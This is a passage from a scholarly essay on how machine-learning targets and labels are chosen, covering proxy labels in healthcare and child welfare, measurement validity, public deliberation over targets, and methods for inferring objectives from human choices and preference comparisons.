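Choosing a better proxy can reduce the first of these, but the rest can remain even if every record is accurate. Guerdan and colleagues recommend looking for such problems with the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier research on child-welfare tools. It involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and asking what concerns would remain. With the cost label, nearly all of them would, since a perfect forecast of bills would still rank many Black patients below healthier white ones.

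Tal applies much the same reasoning to patient death, a label that seems beyond dispute. In 1995 a team that included Rich Caruana trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at greatest risk. One model learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Physicians helped the team find the likely reason, which was that asthmatics often went straight to intensive care and received aggressive treatment. The deaths were counted correctly, and asthmatics did die less often. But a hospital that relied on the model would have given asthmatics a lower priority and taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

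Tal calls this gap *target specification bias*. The doctors wanted to know who would die if all patients received the same care. No hospital has records of that, because doctors rightly treat patients differently, and withholding intensive care from asthmatics to collect such data would be indefensible. The usual accuracy figures don't reveal the problem because they compare predictions with actual deaths.

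Tal bases a remedy on atomic clocks. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore vary the density of the atoms in a clock, estimate what its frequency would be at zero density, and include the uncertainty of this estimate when they report the clock's accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical models to report accuracy against the target as doctors define it, with the extra uncertainty included. This is good advice, but physicists have an excellent theory of caesium and can repeat the experiment whenever they like. A hospital estimating how asthmatics would have fared with ordinary care has to rely on assumptions with much less support, and confounding may prevent a reliable estimate.

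There is also no agreed amount of evidence that makes a label good enough. Wallach and colleagues admit that the question has no definitive answer, and ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. That is sensible, but high-stakes decisions often can't wait. The hospital could check its bills against blood tests it already had. A court has no comparable record of undetected crime, and it still has to decide today whom to release.

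### How often researchers test their measures

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose ways for computers to measure abstract social concepts in text. They judged how well each paper supported its measure.

| Type of evidence | Papers with none | Papers with partial evidence | Papers with rigorous evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
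| Reliability | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Definition of the construct | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Predictive validity | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Convergent validity | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Discriminant validity | 6 | 11 | 0 |

Most of the papers defined their concept and showed that their measure was stable, but none rigorously ruled out that it was tracking something else, such as a text's topic or style. The sample is small and covers measures of text rather than training labels in general. Li and colleagues could judge only what the papers reported, and they give no figures for how often independent coders would agree with their judgments.

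Li and colleagues tried part of their own method on a score for gratitude in short comments. Features representing a comment's topic explained about 78% of the variation in the score, which they take as a sign that the score depends heavily on things other than gratitude. But they built those features from word frequencies, and the highest-scoring comments were ones like "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!". People express gratitude with the word "thanks", so the features may have partly captured gratitude itself. A discriminant test requires deciding what belongs to the concept, so the test can contain a disputable theory of its own.

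Jacobs and Wallach attribute the neglect of validity largely to how computer scientists are trained. Mussgnug, in *AI Operationalism*, thinks that some researchers also benefit from this neglect. He discusses a 2015 study by Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues, *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, which trained a model on phone records from Rwanda. The researchers asked about 900 phone users what they owned and turned the answers into a label that approximated the wealth index of a large household survey, the Demographic and Health Survey (DHS). Averaged by district, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the DHS. The paper describes this as predicting poverty, but does not discuss how well an index of possessions captures poverty in Rwanda.

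A family doesn't usually lose its television the month it loses its income, so the index responds slowly to hardship. That makes it an odd choice for a method promoted mainly for providing fresh estimates between surveys. Mussgnug thinks researchers favour the index mostly because it is freely available and because possessions are easier than income to predict from phone records or satellite images. Calling it "poverty" makes the predictions look relevant to policy. It also makes criticism difficult, because anyone who objects that the index isn't poverty seems to be using the word in another sense. The psychologist Edwin Boring closed off debate about intelligence in the same way in 1923 by defining it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

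Mussgnug criticizes only some applications. He cites researchers in the same field who discuss their labels carefully, and he does not accuse the others of a deliberate strategy. He also thinks such provisional definitions can help a young field get started. Motives are hard to infer from wording, and "poverty" in a title may be shorthand. His best argument is that avoiding the confusion takes no expertise, since a researcher who knows nothing about the debates over poverty can still write that the model predicts the DHS wealth index. If he is right, teaching measurement theory to computer scientists won't be enough, and journals and the agencies that use these predictions would have to insist on the narrower wording.

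## The case for deciding the target in public

A researcher who writes that a model predicts the DHS wealth index, and not poverty, has described it honestly. But a government that wants to use the model to distribute aid still has to decide whether to help families who own little or families who have just lost their income, and it can't settle that by testing validity. Some critics of machine learning think most choices of target are like this. They consider choosing a target a political act, so they think the people who will live with the results should have a say in it and be able to argue against building the system at all.

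*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) makes this argument with an old puzzle about heaps. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, at which grain does it stop being a heap? Some philosophers think there is an exact number that nobody knows. If "safe" and "fair" work the same way, developers can find their boundaries by gathering more data, for instance on what people choose. Other philosophers think that nothing fixes the number, or that it depends on how a community uses the word. If that is true of "safe", more data won't locate the boundary, and somebody has to draw it. The paper uses *normative uncertainty* for a gap in knowledge and *normative indeterminacy* for the absence of any agreed standard. Dobbe and colleagues think mathematics can help with uncertainty, but that indeterminacy calls for deliberation.

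The term *hard choice* comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better, but the options aren't equal either, because they are valuable in such different ways. A child-protection agency might face one when it decides how many innocent families to investigate to find one more child in danger. Chang was writing about one person's decision. In a public agency, parents, children and officials have different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

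Dobbe and colleagues want developers to provide ways to object when they define the problem, choose the inputs, decide what to optimise and put the system to use. If people still disagree, they want not building the system to remain an option. They also ask whether people can leave a system ("exit") or change it ("voice"). A parent cannot opt out of a child-protection agency the way a viewer can leave a video site, so voice matters more for the agency's system. The framework is conceptual, and an agency that adopted it would still have to decide whose objections count and when to end the discussion.

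In *Discipline and Label* (2024), Smart, Wang and colleagues regard the hand-made labels that engineers call "ground truth" as a consensus that people construct. Experts and developers define the categories and write them into instructions for annotators, most of whom live in poorer countries and have little chance to question them. In practice, whoever pays for the labels decides what they mean. For example, an annotator in Kenya might have to sort photographs of Americans by race, using categories that an American client chose. Social categories also change as people adopt or reject them, so a label can preserve an outdated category.

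Smart and colleagues call their method genealogy, which means explaining a practice by tracing its origins and the people and institutions behind it. Such a history gives a reason to be careful with agreement among annotators, who may agree only because they are all following the same instructions. But it can't show that a label is wrong, because a definition that a client imposed may still be good.

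### A presumption against prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*, arguing that developers should not make some predictions unless they can justify them. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight deployed systems in detail. The eight were COMPAS and systems for child welfare, hiring, student dropout, lending, suicide risk, medical care and life insurance. They raise seven objections to predictive optimisation.

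| Objection | An example they give |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a move to another city, which extra help won't prevent |
| The target differs from the construct | A salesperson's sales figures leave out rudeness to customers and colleagues |
| The training data differ from the place of use | In some places that use one bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
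| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two inputs nearly matches COMPAS, which has access to 137 |
| Technical fixes cannot remove unequal errors | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose scores mean the same for both will wrongly flag innocent people at different rates |
| People cannot contest the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
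| People can game the system | COMPAS asks defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal |

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of each of the seven objections in each of the eight systems and found some in all 56 cases. They classed the evidence as concrete in 22 cases and as partial or circumstantial in the other 34, partly because some companies disclose so little. They chose the systems for their importance, so the results don't show how common these flaws are in predictive tools generally.

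They doubt that better engineering would fix the flaws, because they come from steps that every such system requires. A hospital could run an experiment to learn which patients benefit from extra care, but it would lose the main attraction of prediction, that it works cheaply with existing records. Predicting an outcome can also narrow what an institution considers doing about it. A court that has predictions of who will miss hearings will tend to ask whom to jail, although reminding defendants of the date makes them more likely to turn up.

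Wang and colleagues' most persuasive example is an imaginary state that lets teenagers drive only if a model predicts they are unlikely to crash. The state expects fewer accidents and more licensed teenagers. But families can't plan because they don't know when a child will qualify, some move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their child's score, and a teenager who fails can't find out why. Most people would probably prefer a minimum age and a driving test, even if the model predicted crashes better. Wang and colleagues think other uses of prediction seem more acceptable mainly because people are used to them.

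They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to answer all seven objections before using one. This presumption of illegitimacy is weak when a travel agency chooses whom to send advertisements and strong when a state decides whom to jail. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harms.

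### Removal from home as a sign of maltreatment

The child-welfare tool among the eight is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether to investigate the family. The tool gives the screener a score from 1 to 20, based on county records such as past referrals, jail, juvenile probation and use of mental health services. State law already requires an investigation when the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the score matters mainly for less serious allegations of neglect.

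The county wants to know which children are in danger, but the tool predicts something else. According to Allegheny County (2019), it estimates the chance that a child will later enter foster care. This rests on the theory that the county removes children who are maltreated and leaves the others at home. The theory isn't silly, since removal is a drastic step, and officials who have investigated a family know more than a screener with a phone call to go on. But removal is a decision by the county as well as a fact about the family:

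P(removal) = P(maltreatment) × P(removal | maltreatment) + P(no maltreatment) × P(removal | no maltreatment)

Suppose two families each have a 10% chance of maltreating a child. If the richer family maltreated its child, the county would notice and remove the child 40% of the time. It would never remove the child otherwise, so that child's chance of removal is 4%. The county knows the poorer family better, so it would catch maltreatment there 60% of the time, but when there was none, it would mistake poverty for neglect and remove the child 5% of the time. That child's chance of removal is 10.5% (6% plus 4.5%). A perfect forecast of removal would be more than twice as high for the poorer family, although the children are in equal danger.

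The numbers are invented, but Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) raise the same worry about poverty in *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk*. They argue that "neglect" is broad enough to justify government oversight of families who are simply poor. The tool could also confirm its own predictions, because a high score leads to an investigation, which makes removal more likely, and the removal then becomes a label for the next version.

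The American Civil Liberties Union's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, examined other decisions in the tool's design. The version they audited was trained on referrals made between 2010 and 2014, before the tool existed, so its training labels were largely free of this feedback.

One decision was to give each household the highest score of any child in it. If three siblings score 5, 10 and 18, the screener sees an 18 or a "high risk" label, even if the call was about the child who scored 5. A household score of 18 or more normally requires an investigation if at least one child is under 16, though a supervisor can override this. In the county's data, this rule labels 33% of households with a Black member as high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

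Another decision was to use records of juvenile probation, which affected 27% of households with a Black member and 9% of others. The tool gave a child who was later removed a higher score than one who was not 73.9% of the time with these records, and 73.7% of the time when the auditors retrained it without them. The auditors got the same result when they left out a different set of inputs, which record whether anyone in the household had ever been in jail, been on juvenile probation or qualified for public benefits. A parent cannot change such a record, and a stay in jail counts even if it never led to a conviction.

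This is the best evidence in the Allegheny case for the political view. If accuracy is almost the same either way, the county can't use it to settle whether a parent's old jail record should count against them, so someone has to decide on other grounds. However, the auditors measured accuracy against removal throughout. They changed the inputs and how scores were presented, but they didn't try a different target.

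They asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no reply when they published. The county had defended the tool earlier, in response to an ethical review it commissioned from the philosopher Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies. According to an older version of Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page, Dare and Gambrill found the tool ethically appropriate, chiefly because it was more accurate than the alternatives, and thought that not using the most accurate method would itself raise ethical problems. The county agreed that the tool was more accurate than existing practice and said it was also more transparent.

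But the developers measured its accuracy mainly by how well it predicted removal, so this defence works only if removal is a good sign of maltreatment. At launch they compared the tool to a mammogram, but Wang and colleagues note that a later study by the developers found the original accuracy estimates too high because of data leakage (information that should have been kept out of training had got in).

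The county has a better argument, based on how screeners worked before the tool. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a report on the tool's methods, explains that screeners had to absorb a lot of information quickly and often relied heavily on the allegation itself. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) also provides some evidence that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations, opened cases and removals. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool.

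Critics cite a study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues that seems to show the opposite. If screeners had followed the tool exactly, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, but the screeners' own decisions reduced it to 9. The two studies make different comparisons, so both can be right. Screeners with the tool may treat families more equally than they did without it, and also more equally than the tool would on its own. But a smaller racial gap doesn't show that the county is investigating the right families.

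Allegheny County was still using the tool in late 2026. Its current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page describes the score as an estimate of a child's chance of "experiencing harm" within two years. Unless the county has changed the target since 2019, this wording presents the disputed theory as fact.

The county lists community engagement among the steps it took before launch, but its 2014 call for proposals had already asked for predictive risk modelling. Officials had probably chosen the tool's basic purpose before residents discussed it, whereas Dobbe and colleagues want people involved while the problem is still being defined.

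### Letting people compare targets

Arguing about a target is hard without seeing what difference it makes. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a free web simulator that shows this difference for hiring. Users move sliders to set how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and restraint matter in a "good employee". The simulator applies these weights to real people's scores on cognitive tests, labels 100 of the top 15% as good employees, and trains a model to find similar people. Users then repeat this with a second definition and compare the two models, which often differ greatly in whom they select, for example in the proportions of men and women.

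Gala and colleagues report no tests with users, which they leave to future work. Their simulator also cannot show which definition would find people who are good at the job, because the labels come from cognitive tests, not job performance.

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested how software affects people's choice of target. Their 48 participants were science and technology students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, so the results may not apply to the general public. The participants worked with data from a survey of students during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task they chose a label for whether the pandemic had harmed a student's mental health, and in another they chose one for whether it had harmed academic performance. They could use one of ten survey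 answers or combine two, which gave 55 options. The software quickly trained a model on each label they tried and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it found.

Each participant used two of four versions of the software. One made no recommendations, one ranked labels by sensitivity, and one ranked them by relevance to the goal. The fourth used both measures and put first the labels that no other label exceeded on both. A language model estimated relevance by comparing the wording of the label with that of the goal, and its estimates agreed with students' judgements about as well as students agreed with one another.

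People who saw no relevance scores chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant. Those who got no recommendations began with relevant labels and drifted away from them as they tried to improve sensitivity. Showing relevance scores reduced this loss of relevance, but sensitivity was somewhat lower. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured relevance by the participants' own judgements. Yet with all four versions, participants typically described their final choice as "moderately relevant", so they seem not to have noticed how much the software had influenced them.

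An agency that gave residents a tool like this could therefore steer their choice just by deciding which numbers to display. Relevance scores help, but they are also proxies, because two phrases can be close in meaning even if one is a poor measure of the other.

### Limits of a public decision

A town meeting could vote unanimously that the police catch offenders equally often in districts A and B and still be wrong. It could also be wrong about whether removal tracks maltreatment. Dobbe and colleagues can accept this, because they call for deliberation where there is no agreed standard. But a public meeting may not separate the factual claim in a target from the choice of values. People who think the police are unfair may vote against the target for that reason, without anyone checking how unfair the police are.

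Defenders of public choice can reply that officials have to act before the facts are known, and the public should help decide which mistakes to risk. The people affected may also know things that the developers don't. Wang and colleagues cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who found that angry neighbours or relatives could raise a family's Allegheny score by making nuisance calls. Parents who have been through this could warn developers that a count of past calls partly measures how well a family gets on with its neighbours.

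Participants may also know too little to choose well, and organised groups may dominate the discussion. Wang and colleagues concede that when governments set priorities by category, an interest group can get its own members added to the list. They think the answer is rules simple enough for people to debate. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, the authorities gave priority to groups such as older people and health workers instead of calculating each person's risk of death. People could understand these categories and debate whether health workers deserved to go first because of the risks they had taken, as well as for their own protection.

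Technical proposals can also fail because of their own flaws. One plan would have allocated donated kidneys by predicting how many years of life each patient would gain. It was rejected partly because the predictions were too inaccurate. Another reason was that it would have favored patients whose kidneys failed when they were younger, which would have given people less reason to look after their kidneys.

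The hardest objection is that a hotline screener without a score still has to make a private forecast, as defenders of risk tools argue about judges. Most of the seven objections apply to this forecast as well. The screener doesn't know which children are really in danger, may judge poor families more harshly, and can be fooled by a malicious caller. Putting the burden of proof only on the developer would exempt the existing practice from the same questions. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) favours evaluating such systems as interventions instead of by their predictions alone, which here would mean comparing what happens to families with and without the tool.

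Introducing a score doesn't remove human judgement either. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high or low ones, and seldom changed their decisions to match. Caseworkers who disagreed with a score said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. If this is typical, giving up such tools may change less than either their supporters or their critics expect.

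Wang and colleagues suggest replacing some predictions with partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. That could work for research grants or college places, but they doubt it suits bail, and it would be a strange way to decide which children to check on. Published rules are more promising for child protection. Pennsylvania already has one, which requires an investigation of every allegation of abuse or severe neglect. A county could add another, such as investigating whenever a child under three has been the subject of two earlier calls, and residents could read it and argue about it. But that rule would assume that earlier calls are a sign of danger, and the county would need evidence for this, just as it does for its theory about removal.

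## The case for learning the objective from people

A county that replaces a risk score with a published rule still has to choose the rule in advance, and it may choose badly. Many AI researchers think it is a mistake to give a system any fixed objective. They want the system to infer its objective from people's behaviour and to stay uncertain about it, so that it acts cautiously or asks a question when it has too little evidence.

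### A written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea even to objectives that a designer has written down. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, so she writes a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a score. She never thinks about lava, so her rule has no sensible score for it, and a robot that follows the rule literally may drive straight into it.

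The method starts from the reasons Alice had for writing the rule she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a rule if it leads to behaviour she really wants in the environment she has in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote. Since there was no lava in training, a rule with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training as a rule with a bonus for it. Alice's choice is therefore no evidence for either rule over the other, so the robot has to allow for both. If it plans for the worst of the plausible rules, it drives around the lava.

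In simulations on small grid maps, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. All the robots did worse when their only information about the terrain came from a classifier that had not been trained on lava. The method can also make a robot too cautious, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their simple model of designers' errors leaves out systematic bias. That omission would matter a great deal for the hospital software that used medical costs as a proxy for illness. Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer did not foresee, but it assumes that the stated objective worked well in those she did. The cost label ranked Black patients too low even in ordinary hospital records, so a system using inverse reward design would have taken the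 choice of label as evidence that its makers wanted this ranking.

The method also assumes that a true reward exists. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, describes it as something the designer knows implicitly. This is plausible for Alice and the lava. But if Dobbe and colleagues are right that some standards are indeterminate, a child-protection agency may have no settled view, even an implicit one, of how many needless investigations are acceptable.

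### From choices to scores

Developers of chatbots mostly learn rewards from raters' choices between two answers. To get from choices to scores, they need a theory of how people choose. The usual one is a rule from psychology and economics, the Luce–Shepard choice rule, under which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If r(A) and r(B) are the values of answers A and B, then

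P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the standard preference model, which researchers also call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two answers are equally good, the rater chooses A half the time. If A is better by one point, the rater chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is better by two points, 88%. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change them.

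The formula puts everything a rater cares about on one scale, so it cannot represent what Chang calls a hard choice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom. If people split evenly over such a choice, the formula treats the two options as equally good.

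The formula also assumes that preferences are stable, so scores can't depend on the time of day or the previous question. It makes the chance of an error depend only on the difference in value. It therefore predicts that raters comparing two limericks will make as many mistakes as raters comparing two mathematical proofs, provided the differences in quality are the same. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the wrong answer gets the higher score, because the formula has no term for a mistake that most people make.

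Some of this is testable. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the formula implies a one-point difference in score for each pair, so raters should choose A over C 88% of the time. A different result would show that the formula is wrong somewhere. The expected result would be less informative, because raters with a consistent bias towards confident answers could produce it too.

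### Three explanations of one habit

Even complete knowledge of people's behaviour would not reveal what they want, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

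Suppose someone drinks tea every morning and never coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| How the person chooses | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What the person drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Always picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The second explanation is available for any behaviour, however complicated. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

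−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If a sensible account of someone's wants and biases fits their behaviour, so does an account in which they want exactly the opposite but choose actions as if their wants were reversed, because the two reversals cancel. A third account also fits, in which their way of choosing actions ignores rewards and so produces the same behaviour with a reward of zero or any other reward.

Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Economists call this an identification problem, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes it as the defining challenge of econometrics. The arrest counts in districts A and B had the same problem.

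A poker game illustrates the ambiguity, since opposite motives can lead to the same move. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, but she stays in the game. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have the cards. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them.

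Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one that the shortest computer program can produce. They argue in four steps that this method fails.

1. Any program that produces a planner and a reward needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
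2. The explanations in the table need only a few lines beyond that description. One can give a point to whatever the person does and nothing to anything else, and add a planner that picks the highest score. These explanations are therefore among the shortest possible.
3. A sensible explanation has to include more, such as which purchases were mistakes and how large each mistake was. It is therefore probably longer.
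4. Reversing both parts of the sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't separate what a person wants from its opposite.

The third step is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". The other steps hold for any reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only by building that explanation into the language.

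We are confident that tea drinkers don't hate tea, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this confidence comes from a theory about people in general, not from watching them drink tea. They call such a theory a "normative assumption", and think people can often agree about each other's motives because they share many of these assumptions. Asking people what they want still requires one, because their answers are also behaviour, and interpreting them takes a theory of how honest people are and how well they know themselves.

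The realistic disputes are about milder cases. A man who gambles away his wages may enjoy gambling more than anything else he could buy, or he may want to stop but be unable to. Records of his bets fit both accounts, and a system trained on them will help him gamble or help him stop depending on which theory its developers gave it.

### Judging steps or judging decisions

Different theories of how people choose can produce different rewards, even in a simple game. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared two such theories for choices between short clips of a robot or vehicle. Under the usual theory, *partial return*, people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. Under the alternative, *regret*, they judge how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones.

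Suppose a van loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination. Two clips start with the van five steps away. In one it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other two steps away from it.

| | Towards the destination | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible points from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best possible points after the clip ends | −3 | −7 |
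| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Under partial return, the clips are equally good and raters should split evenly. Under regret, the standard formula predicts that 98% will prefer the van that heads for its destination. If raters do choose this way, a developer who assumes partial return will conclude that the two steps towards the destination earned four more points than the two steps away, although every step earned the same. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mismatch.

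Choices based on partial return also don't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. If every step earned one point instead of losing one, both clips would score +2, and raters who judged by partial return would still split evenly. Such a change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so these raters' choices cannot show whether the van should hurry to its destination or drive around forever to collect points. Raters who judged by regret would choose differently in the two cases.

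To test which theory describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game in which reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Fifty people made 1,812 choices between clips of the game. Regret predicted these choices better, with an average error of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. It also needed fewer choices to produce a van that drove well. Both theories worked with enough data, but the researchers had gathered a second batch of choices specifically to help partial return. Without that batch, partial return produced a van that did worse than one moving at random.

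The researchers excluded participants who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, on the grounds that they had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. This was reasonable, because everyone had learned the pay-offs. It is also a small example of a normative assumption, because the choices alone could have come from someone who understood the game and wanted to hit the sheep.

It is less clear how much the distinction matters for chatbots, where a "clip" is usually one whole answer. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the main method of training language models on human preferences follows from either theory. But the scores still mean different things under the two theories. If a chatbot guesses a date and happens to be right, a rater who judges outcomes will reward the guess, and a rater who judges decisions may not. Knox and colleagues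 suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is worded. Developers could therefore instruct raters to choose in the way the training formula assumes. The formula should then fit the raters' choices better, but those choices would partly reflect the instructions.

### When raters want different things

Raters also differ from one another, but the standard formula uses one set of scores for all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or how the rater understood the instructions.

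They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Suppose a fifth of the raters are poor and value the mention at +10, while the rest find it slightly annoying and value it at −1. The average value is +1.2, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. But four-fifths of raters choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer about 1.4 points higher. Training the chatbot on these scores will teach it to leave the grant out.

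Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from the same choices. In their example, answer A is worth nothing to anyone, and two equally large groups disagree about the value of answer B.

| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Value of B to the first group | +3 | +1 |
| Value of B to the second group | −1 | −3 |
| Average value of B | +1 | −1 |
| Share of raters who choose B over A | 50% | 50% |

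On average, B is better than A in case one and worse in case two, but the choices are the same in both cases. A comparison records which answer someone prefers, not how much they care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the standard method, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons an answer wins. In one of their examples, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. A beats both of the other answers and has the highest average value. But it wins only 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 65% (the average of 40% and 90%), so the reward model ranks B first. Without C, A would have come first. A developer can therefore change which answer wins by adding a poor answer to the comparisons. A rater who favours A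 could also help it by pretending to prefer C to B.

The standard method ranks answers by average value in one important case, when raters' disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, as random noise would. But in the grant example, raters disagree mostly about one kind of answer, and the people with the most at stake lose.

Their remedy is to train a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so that a reward model could not predict the standard from the question. Then they gave the models 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful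 answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range of scores did not help by itself, but it did when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. This caution suits jailbreaks, but in the grant example it would again keep the information from poor students, because the low end for mentioning the grant is −1 and leaving it out scores 0. A range of scores can reveal a disagreement, but somebody still has to decide whose view should count for more.

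### Beyond preferences, or good enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see such problems as a reason to stop treating preferences as the foundation. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and often do so only when they face a choice. A record that someone preferred one answer doesn't include the reason, and without it a developer can't tell what the person would want in a new situation.

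A system that learns people's preferences can also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if the only test is whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences, the test can't distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that has shaped what they want. For example, a video service could pass by teaching viewers to like whatever is cheapest to make.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people concerned negotiate these standards. This avoids having to fit all of a person's values on one scale, but it brings back the difficulties of public decisions. They set out a research programme and do not test whether systems built this way behave better.

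They do suggest an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. If developers assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, they can treat many mistakes as the result of saving effort, and give more weight to choices people thought about for longer. This assumption rules out the tea drinker who hates tea, but it is a theory of rationality that comes from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann said such a theory was necessary, and doubted that anyone could make this particular one work in practice.

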